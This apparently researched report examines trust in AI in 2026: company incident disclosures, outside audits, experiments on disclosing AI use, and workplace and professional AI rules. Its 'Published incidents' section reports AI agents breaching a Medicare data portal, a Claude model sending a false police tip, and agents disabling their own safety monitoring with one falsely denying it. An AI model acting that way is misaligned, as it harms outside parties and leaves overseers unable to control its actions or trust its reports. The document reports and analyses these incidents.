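OpenAI could hardly have satisfied everyone. Publishing everything at once overwhelmed the people who had to read it, much as AI-generated bug reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers, but holding results back and picking the first readers made OpenAI a gatekeeper. Both problems arise because one company has a model that nobody outside can use and that produces results faster than people can absorb them. AGMAI's first request was about this situation, and OpenAI did not grant it.

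### Published incidents

OpenAI publicised its successes in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly reported failures, some of which affected people who had never chosen to deal with either company.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

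On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring and one had then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The admission was candid, but it could reasonably leave a reader more worried than before.

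Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

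If Anthropic took most of the two months to notice the false tip, the delay reflects poor monitoring, which is a matter of ability. If it noticed quickly and then waited to tell those affected, the problem is closer to integrity. A company that wants people to judge it fairly would have to publish when each incident happened, when staff found it and when they told those affected.

Both companies also restricted their own work, which is better evidence of concern than a blog post. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

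The number of published incidents is a poor guide to which company is safest. OpenAI's count of 19 depends on how much work its agents did, how hard its staff looked and how much it chose to publish. A company that has published nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for any. Companies that disclose incidents can also face investigation. Reuters (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. The Commission may have good reason to investigate, but other companies could conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

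### Outside auditors

Outside auditors could make the public less dependent on what companies choose to reveal. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they exist.

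Companies that hire their own auditors can also replace them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year randomised experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

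For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. Whether the new audits deserve trust will depend heavily on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

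OpenAI has also started a pilot in which outside organisations work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and whether its models behave as intended. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Assessors with access to staff and internal systems could find incidents that the company had missed or chosen not to disclose. But this is a pilot at a single company, which launched it voluntarily.

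### Do audits, certificates and admissions raise trust?

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, an average of 83% of people said that assurance measures would make them more willing to trust AI, but they were predicting their own reactions. Experiments can test such predictions, and those on certificates have had conflicting results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems in imagined situations with low and high stakes. A label showing that a system had passed an audit raised people's trust and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people thought that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

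*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski, Nicole Krämer and colleagues, found that seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system. They raised trust only among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. If that holds outside the laboratory, an audit of OpenAI could raise trust only among people who already trust the auditor. It would do less for the many Americans who told Pew that they had little confidence in either AI companies or the government's ability to regulate them, if they see the auditor as part of the industry or the government.

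Research on admissions of error is older and mostly concerns people and ordinary organisations. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a filmed job interview in which an accountant was accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence. Denial worked better against an accusation of dishonesty, though it backfired if evidence of guilt came out later. People seem to forgive an admitted mistake but treat an admission of dishonesty as proof of bad character.

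An AI company might therefore benefit from admitting an agent's error, as long as people see the error as a lapse in competence. If they think the company concealed it for months, the same admission could confirm their suspicion. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in *Stealing Thunder* (2005) that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when somebody else did so first. Both studies compared responses to an existing accusation or crisis, so neither shows that a company ends up with more trust than if the public had never heard of the problem.

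There is little direct evidence on how the events of 2026 affected trust. No published survey appears to have measured trust in OpenAI or Anthropic among the same people before and after the incident reports, or among mathematicians before and after the October release. AGMAI's 600 replies all came after the dispute had begun, from people who chose to answer. The letters and interviews show that some prominent mathematicians were angry, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agreed, or whether openness had made matters better or worse than silence would have.

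OpenAI's own figures show demand rather than trust. By 10 August, before the Navier–Stokes dispute, the company had received more than 13,000 applications for free access, covering up to 65,000 researchers, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. A mathematician could share that expectation and use ChatGPT every day, but still refuse to enter an unpublished idea.

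Pew asked Americans in February 2026 how much confidence they had in companies to develop AI responsibly. If it repeats the question in 2027, it will have results from before and after the incident reports and the first audits, although much else will have changed too. An experiment could isolate the effect of audits by showing a real audit report to a randomly chosen group and only the company's own account to everyone else.

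## Does saying that AI was used make people trust the work?

Many universities, journals and employers ask people to disclose when AI helped with their work, such as a report written with ChatGPT, partly in the hope that openness will reassure readers. In most experiments so far, disclosure has lowered trust instead. Readers often think less of the person who used AI, even when they rate the work itself no lower.

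### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who admits to using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). In the basic design, some participants learned that a person or firm had used AI for a piece of work and others did not, and all rated their trust in that person or firm.

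The researchers tested a wide range of situations. Participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and students, judged subjects that included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. The tasks ranged from routine emails and job application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements, according to the two researchers' EGADE article, *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*

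Trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These figures presumably describe average ratings, so a 16% fall would mean that a rating of 5 dropped to 4.2, not that one student in six stopped trusting the professor.

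Some students in the grading experiment read that a human teaching assistant had done the grading, which tested whether students distrust a professor for delegating it to anyone. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who wrote up her notes on the paper, reports that students trusted the professor less after AI grading than after grading by an assistant. Delegation alone therefore does not explain the loss of trust.

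Schilke and Reimann then looked for conditions that would remove the effect. They tried softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output, but trust still fell. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. The researchers suggest that a disclosure meant to reassure people draws their attention to the practice and makes them question whether it is proper.

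Distrust of machines does not fully explain the result either. People trusted a person who used AI less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone, even though the person could in principle have caught the system's mistakes.

Participants who liked new technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust when someone admitted using AI, but they still lost some. The loss was no smaller among those who knew AI well or used it often. Only having somebody else reveal the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector, reduced trust more than admitting it.

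### Why an admission might lower trust

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure lowers trust because AI use seems less *legitimate*, meaning less proper for someone in that role. People expect a professor to read the essays and a designer to draw. When they learn from a disclosure that this expectation was wrong, they become warier of the person. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation and supported it.

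A follow-up paper, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three parts: whether the conduct is typical, whether the person seems committed to the job, and whether they seem authentic. The researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who found this inappropriate objected that the practice was not yet common, that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and that it seemed insincere.

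This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers defined each kind of legitimacy for participants just before asking how the acquaintance might have violated it. Someone who has just read that legitimate conduct is "common practice" will naturally write about whether using ChatGPT is common. The analysis also leaves out the other 54 people, 42% of the sample, who had no objection.

In the paper's experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15%. With the disclosure, he also seemed less typical, less committed and less authentic. The results were consistent with people first noticing that the conduct is unusual and then doubting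 his commitment and sincerity. The researchers acknowledge that they measured these impressions without varying them separately, so the order remains a guess.

People also particularly expect a manager to write a dismissal letter himself. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Scott Claessens and two colleagues, which found that people judged AI use harshly for social tasks but much less harshly for practical ones such as writing code or organising a schedule. The penalty for using AI on a stock report might therefore be small.

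If the sequence is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because people would no longer find it unusual. But the 2025 finding about frequent users is some evidence against this. They know from their own habits that AI use is common, and they still marked others down.

### How colleagues, employers and patients judge AI users

Other researchers have measured what people think of AI users without asking about trust. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In the first, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary software dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less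 willing to mention the tool.

Their fears were justified. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. Across 384 different descriptions, the employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

The last two experiments found exceptions. In one, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if the candidate they chose performed well. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it a lot tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the other, people who did not use AI thought AI users were lazy and a poor fit for manual work such as taking notes by hand. When the job was to send personalised emails, the penalty disappeared and AI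 users seemed slightly better suited than others.

Frequent users were more lenient in these experiments but not in Schilke and Reimann's, possibly because the two teams asked different questions. A manager who uses AI daily can think that a candidate who does the same will be productive, yet still trust a colleague's report a little less after learning that ChatGPT drafted it.

Software engineers, who use AI more than almost any other profession, penalise it too. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review the same piece of code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Women and older workers were penalised more than others for identical code. A reviewer could defend some penalty, because code written with AI's help is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone, but that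 does not justify the difference between groups.

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians thought a physician who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Describing the AI as a way to verify the physician's own decision only partly reduced this effect.

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some advertisements stated that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, and others stated that it never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, and were less willing to book an appointment with them or follow their treatment plan. The effects were moderate at most. The statement about AI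 accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to book that other factors left unexplained.

That comparison probably exaggerates the penalty for disclosing AI use, because some patients will be drawn to a doctor who claims never to use AI, and most real doctors say nothing either way. The penalty was larger among people under 45 than among older people. This age analysis was unplanned, but its result fits Pew's finding that young Americans have become more worried about AI, and it gives little support to the idea that the penalty will fade as a generation used to chatbots grows older.

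### Workers who ignore good advice when someone is watching

Most of these experiments asked people to judge strangers in invented situations. Almog (2026) examined in *Barriers to AI Adoption* what real workers do when they expect to be judged. He hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After the worker gave a first answer for each picture, they saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the system was right 85% of the time.

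The workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay. For one randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
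| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Across 50 pictures, workers under observation switched their answers about two fewer times and made one or two more mistakes. They spent slightly longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation, which would have made 85% of their answers correct. The workers already relied on the AI too little, and being observed made them rely on it even less.

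Almog had tried to remove the reason for the worry. He told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. He also told a third group that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork. That group avoided the AI just as much.

To learn what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would compliment their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When workers believed the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. They apparently worried that switching made them look unsure of themselves.

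When Almog later asked returning workers to score each other, they confirmed the fear. Their pay depended on picking an accurate partner, yet they treated three extra switches to the AI as slightly worse than one wrong answer. That is a heavy penalty. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her own answer and *k* the chance that the AI is right. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever *p* is less than *k*. If each switch also costs her *c*, measured in correct answers, she should switch only when *p* is less than *k* − *c*. With *k* at 0.85 and *c* at about a third, the limit is roughly 0.52. A worker who expected her peers' penalty would keep an answer she was 60% sure of, even though the AI's answer was more likely to be right. (The AI may be less reliable on pictures where the two disagree, which would make the mistake smaller.)

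The AI in this experiment recognised pictures rather than generating content, and the specialist saw a record of its use rather than a statement from the worker. But employers who track chatbot use create much the same situation. Almog's result suggests that making AI use visible can lower the quality of the work as well as the worker's reputation.

### Labels on news, pictures and writing

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2024), showed Americans news articles that AI had generated. People who saw a label saying so found the news less trustworthy, but they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, so a news organisation that labels its articles may lose trust mainly among these readers.

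Liz Lohn, director of product and AI at the Financial Times, told Tech Monitor that AI disclaimers eroded trust among subscribers who pay a high price, and that some had cancelled.

Results for other material are less uniform. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when a label attributed them to AI. But in the experiments that Scientific American described, learning how AI art is made did not change how attractive people found it. The evidence is more consistent for fiction and other creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it.

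Advertising is an exception, since disclosure there had both positive and negative effects, according to the experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). The paper also notes that the studies it reviews used only American, Dutch and British participants. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in rich countries like these trust AI less than people in emerging economies do. Nobody seems to have tested whether Nigerians or Indians would penalise disclosure.

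The clearest gain in trust comes from research writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers saw research summaries with different statements about how much a person and an AI model had contributed. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), which summarises the results, readers found summaries written by a person and edited by AI the clearest, and those written entirely by AI the least trustworthy. Without a statement, readers speculated about where the text had come from instead of judging its quality. A statement ended the speculation and made readers trust the text more.

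All of those readers had used AI models and evidently suspected AI from the start, which may explain why the results differ from Schilke and Reimann's. Disclosure is bad news for a reader who assumed that a person did everything, but it can reassure one who feared that AI did everything. As more readers come to suspect AI by default, admitting to a little help may become an advantage.

### The reader gains and the honest worker pays

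Readers have good reasons to want to know whether AI was used. A well-written cover letter used to be informative to recruiters because writing one took skill and effort. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made employers and start-up investors 4% to 9% less accurate at identifying the good ones. Accuracy improved for applicants from countries where English is not the main language, presumably because language no longer hid their ability. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports field experiments in which recruiters who learned about the AI use changed how they weighed the information in a cover letter. Knowing about AI use helps readers judge how much to trust a text, as does knowing which parts of a report to check for invented references.

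The worker who discloses AI use is the one who loses trust. The published summaries do not say how much more trust she would lose by being found out, so suppose, with invented numbers, that she loses 16 points by admitting it and 24 by being found out. She then loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of being found out is above two thirds (16 divided by 24). If being found out doubled the loss, the threshold would be one half. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann advise that being upfront may be the better policy, but the example shows why this holds only for people who are fairly likely to get caught.

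People who don't disclose that they used AI probably won't be found out on a single piece of good work. Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages of professional quality and found that people did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. Revealing the AI use later substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness, while disclosing it at the outset preserved the institution's credibility. A health agency that publishes hundreds of messages faces a much greater risk than someone who sends one letter. If each message had an independent 5% chance of exposure, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 was exposed, and a single exposure could make people doubt the other 19.

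People who say nothing about AI can also be penalised on suspicion, even if they never used it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (Wu and Jiao, 2026) cites a study in which recruiters rated applicants they strongly suspected of using AI 40.6% lower than those they did not suspect, whether or not the applicants had used it. An applicant who used no AI can therefore lose a job because her prose is fluent but conventional enough to raise suspicion.

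### Could the penalty be avoided?

One proposal is to make AI use so normal that admitting it carries no stigma. The best support comes from pre-ChatGPT research described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* People distrusted writing they attributed to AI only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI work, so the distrust might disappear in a workplace where everyone uses AI and everyone knows it. Reif and colleagues' finding about emails also suggests this.

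In almost all workplaces, however, some people still don't use AI, and a manager can't make its use normal by announcing it. Almog told workers that only accuracy counted, but they didn't act as if they believed it. The engineers in Acar and colleagues' experiment belong to a profession where most people already use AI. Norms may need to cover which uses are proper as well as how common AI use is. For example, a team could agree that AI may draft test scripts but not performance reviews.

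A second idea is to describe what the human did. Schilke and Reimann found that a statement about human review did not prevent the fall in trust. In a study of 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that readers penalised messages written with AI's help as well as those written by AI alone. Glessmer mentions an experiment on medical advice in which labelling answers as coming from a doctor assisted by AI did not significantly improve people's ratings of them. However, the clinicians in Yang and colleagues' study gave some credit for using AI only to verify a decision.

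Readers have little reason to give much credit to a claim of human review, since anyone can make one. Researchers, editors and reviewers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure in academic papers as an honour system without any proof. Some preferred to keep their own statements vague, and one worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much more. Toff and Simon found that most of the loss of trust disappeared when the labelled articles listed their sources. Unlike a claim of human review, a list of sources lets readers check the work themselves.

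In Wu and Jiao's survey of 375 people, those who thought a coworker relied more on AI helped that coworker less. This had more to do with suspecting that the coworker was avoiding responsibility than with suspecting laziness. People who disclose AI use could address that suspicion by adding a sentence such as "I checked the figures and will answer for any mistakes", though nobody appears to have tested this.

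The third proposal is to label only high-stakes uses, such as medical advice or news about an election, and leave routine emails unlabeled. This would spare workers many small penalties for disclosing AI use and keep readers from getting so used to labels that they ignore them. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

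No experiment described here compares selective labels with labels on everything. One known danger of selective labels is that readers might take an unlabelled article for purely human work. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020): when only some false headlines carried warnings, people became more inclined to believe the false headlines without them. The penalty for disclosing AI use would also remain wherever a label was still needed, including for the doctors whose patients became less willing to follow a treatment plan.

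### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that a voluntary system puts honest people at a disadvantage. They lose trust when they say they used AI, while colleagues who hide it look better by comparison. A rule that everyone obeyed would remove that disadvantage and give readers the information they want. It would also show how common AI use is, which might eventually reduce the loss of trust.

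A rule that only some people obey makes the unfairness worse, because those who comply still lose trust. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that compulsory disclosure needs strict enforcement, and suggest AI detectors. Detectors are a poor remedy because they can accuse people falsely. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023) that detectors of the time wrongly labelled more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, though both detectors and AI models have changed since then. People lose more trust when they are exposed than when they admit using AI, so each false alarm would impose the larger loss on someone who had not used it. Drafts and a document's editing history are better evidence, although few readers would go through them.

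Requiring people to disclose their use of AI could also discourage them from using it when it would help. The workers in Almog's study could not hide their use of AI, and they responded by rejecting recommendations that would have made them more accurate. If a hospital required doctors to tell their supervisors every time they consulted an AI system, the doctors might consult it less and make worse diagnoses. The same reluctance would do some good if the tool were unreliable.

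The value of disclosing AI use depends largely on who is told. A client who has to check a report needs to know which parts AI wrote, and a hospital investigating a mistake needs to know what the software recommended. The person who decides on a doctor's promotion may not need to know either. An employer could keep a full record of AI use for tracing errors and leave it out of performance reviews, but staff would have to believe that the two were separate.

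## What do responsible-use guidelines say, and who enforces them?

Responsible-use guidelines are the rules an employer, profession or community sets on when and how people may use AI. Many employers call theirs an acceptable-use policy. If an employer promises to keep records of AI use out of performance reviews, that promise belongs in these guidelines.

Guidelines could build trust among workers and clients. Careful workers who fear breaking an unwritten rule learn how they may use AI, and clients learn what someone checked before the work reached them. Both also learn who is responsible for mistakes, which they need to know because nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an AI tool. But clients have little reason to trust that the work was checked if workers who skip the checks face no consequences.

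### An employer's policy, clause by clause

DORA's *The cost of ambiguity* warns that without clear guidance, some developers avoid AI because they fear breaking an unstated rule, while others use unvetted tools. It recommends sorting uses into three groups: prohibited, permitted with guardrails, and allowed. Pasting customers' personal data into a public chatbot is prohibited. Using the company's own code with an approved business tool is permitted with guardrails. Using AI for routine code, or for ideas that involve no company data, is allowed and encouraged.

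A software company might turn this advice into the policy below. The wording is invented, and the clauses on review, disclosure and responsibility cover topics that DORA's guide does not.

| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Approved tools | Use the tools on this list. If you want another one, ask, and we will answer within five working days. |
| Permitted data | Never put customers' personal data into a public chatbot. Put our code only into tools marked "business". |
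| Tasks | AI may draft tests and routine code. A second engineer must approve any AI-written change to payments. |
| Human review | Before you submit a change, run the tests and make sure you can explain every line. |
| Disclosure | Mark changes that AI mostly wrote. We use the marks to trace faults, never in performance reviews. |
| Responsibility | You answer to us for checking your work. We answer to customers for the product. |
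| Updating | We review this page every three months and announce changes two weeks ahead. |

A list of approved tools will not achieve much if it leaves out the ones people want. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports, from the study by Gillespie and colleagues, that 70% used free public tools for work and only 42% used tools their employer provided. An employee who can get a quick answer about a new tool has less reason to use it secretly. Rules on data protect customers most directly, but the company may never learn that someone broke them by pasting a file into a chatbot on her own phone.

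A colleague can test whether a programmer has followed the sample clause by asking them to explain a line of code. "Review all AI output" would be a poor clause, because a quick glance counts as a review. Following the sample clause takes time, so a company that adopts it but still expects the full speed-up from AI gives people a reason to break it.

The clause on responsibility has two halves because, if it only made employees answer for errors, the company could choose an unreliable tool, press everyone to use it and blame them for the results. DORA warns against leaving a policy unchanged while the technology changes, and also against updating it so often that teams cannot keep up.

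Many workers have no AI policy at work, or do not know of one. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) reports that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers said their employer had no AI guidelines or were unsure whether it did, down from 68% a year earlier. In the United States, Gallup found in 2025 that 44% of employees thought their organisation had begun to integrate AI, but only 30% reported any guidelines or formal policy. According to CIO Dive, a survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey found that more than half of employers had no official policy, though very few banned AI.

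The 60% in Henley's survey combines two problems that need different remedies. Some employers still have to write rules, while others have rules that their staff have never seen. DORA therefore advises companies to measure whether employees understand the policy, rather than whether a document exists. It suggests asking employees whether the policy applies to their own work and how clear it is which tools they may use. A payroll clerk could read the whole sample policy and still not know whether she may use AI to check a payslip.

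### Lawyers

The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Its ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to the new tools instead of writing new duties. The opinion is advice, but state courts and disciplinary authorities enforce their own state's rules of conduct, and judges can punish lawyers who mislead them.

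Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, as Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, points out. She also may not charge a client for learning to use a tool she will use regularly. If she spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool to draft a document, she may bill for that time and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved. A lawyer who bills by the hour therefore earns less on each document if she follows the rule.

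The opinion is vaguer about checking. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. She may not need to read every contract in a large set, for example, if she has tested the tool on a smaller number and found its summaries accurate. The committee did not specify how many to test. If she checks 20 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 70 faulty summaries in a set of 500 contracts. She would have to check about 60 without finding an error to bring the limit down to 5%.

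Opposing lawyers find many of the false citations, since they have a strong incentive to look up the cases cited against their client. Judges and their clerks find others. The $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* was mild compared with some later penalties. Law Week Colorado's *ABA Warns Attorneys About AI Disclosures in New Ethics Opinion* mentions disciplinary actions by the state's presiding disciplinary judge. In November 2023, a Colorado lawyer who had filed citations invented by ChatGPT and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others.

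Breaches of confidentiality and unfair billing are much harder to detect than false citations. A false citation appears in a public document that an opposing lawyer is paid to challenge, but a client cannot easily find out which chatbot her lawyer used or how long a draft took. The number of lawyers punished for false citations therefore does not show how well the profession follows the rest of the opinion.

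### Newsrooms and scientific journals

The Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, has relaxed its rules as AI tools have improved. Its 2023 standards barred journalists from using ChatGPT and similar tools to create publishable content, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. Journalists had to treat AI output as unvetted source material and could not use generative AI to alter photos, video or sound. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, AP later allowed some trials, such as AI translations into Spanish that a staff member edited before publication.

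By July 2026, AP journalists could use AI for early research, translation, transcription, summaries and headlines. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AI still could not replace original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and that a journalist had to review all its output. The rules may have changed again since, as *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026) lists an AP announcement in a round-up of 19 October. Journalists apparently remain responsible for their work, as they were when AP introduced its first standards. AP executive Amanda Barrett wrote then, in *Standards around generative AI*, that AP journalists were accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what they shared.

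AP can discipline its staff because it employs them. Freelancers and independent journalists have only voluntary codes, such as that of the Society of Professional Journalists. The society is rewriting its code, partly because of AI and partly because the public has lost trust in the media. Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, reports that the society wants the new code to guide "creator journalists" too, but nobody can enforce it.

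Editors can miss a breach even where the rules are strict. Ars Technica, a technology news site, banned AI-generated material from its articles unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. In February 2026 it retracted an article containing AI-invented quotations from a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. The site's editor apologised, and Futurism later reported that the site had dismissed the reporter. Readers found out only because Shambaugh read the article and noticed that he had never said those things, and an invented statistic would not have been exposed this way.

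Employers break rules on AI as well. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated its journalists' union contract, which required advance notice of new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Staff can seldom bring such a case under a policy written by management.

In January 2023 the Nature editorial *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science* announced that no Springer Nature journal would accept an AI model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work. Researchers who used a language model had to document that use in the paper. The publisher later exempted "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to the grammar, style and readability of text that a person wrote. That boundary is hard to apply, because a chatbot asked to make a clumsy paragraph clearer may also slightly change its argument.

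Authors sometimes reveal undisclosed AI use by accident. In 2023, IOP Publishing retracted a physics paper after a reader noticed that it contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. Disclosing AI use does not ensure that anyone checks the work. In 2024, the publisher Frontiers retracted a paper within days of publishing it because it contained a nonsensical diagram of a rat, which the authors had credited to an AI image generator.

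The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use. When it ran a detector over manuscripts submitted to its journals, the detector flagged about 23% of the abstracts from 2024, but fewer than a quarter of their authors had disclosed using AI.

Publishers cannot safely punish authors based on a poor detector's results. OpenAI's detector, which it withdrew in July 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a journal had used it on 1,000 papers, 200 of which contained undeclared AI text, it would have caught 52 of those and wrongly flagged 72 of the others. Newer detectors are far better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that the best one made almost no errors on longer passages. But a journal also needs to know whether the author had AI draft the text or only polish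 it, and a detector's result is weak evidence about that.

### Screenwriters and actors

Hollywood's rules are contracts, so they also bind the companies that employ writers and actors. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms after the 2023 strike and kept them all in a new contract that runs until May 2030. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio may not require a writer to use AI, and a writer may use it only with the studio's consent. The terms also address one of the fears behind the strike by requiring studios to tell a writer when a script she is given to rework was AI-generated, and to treat her as the first writer, with the pay and credit that follow.

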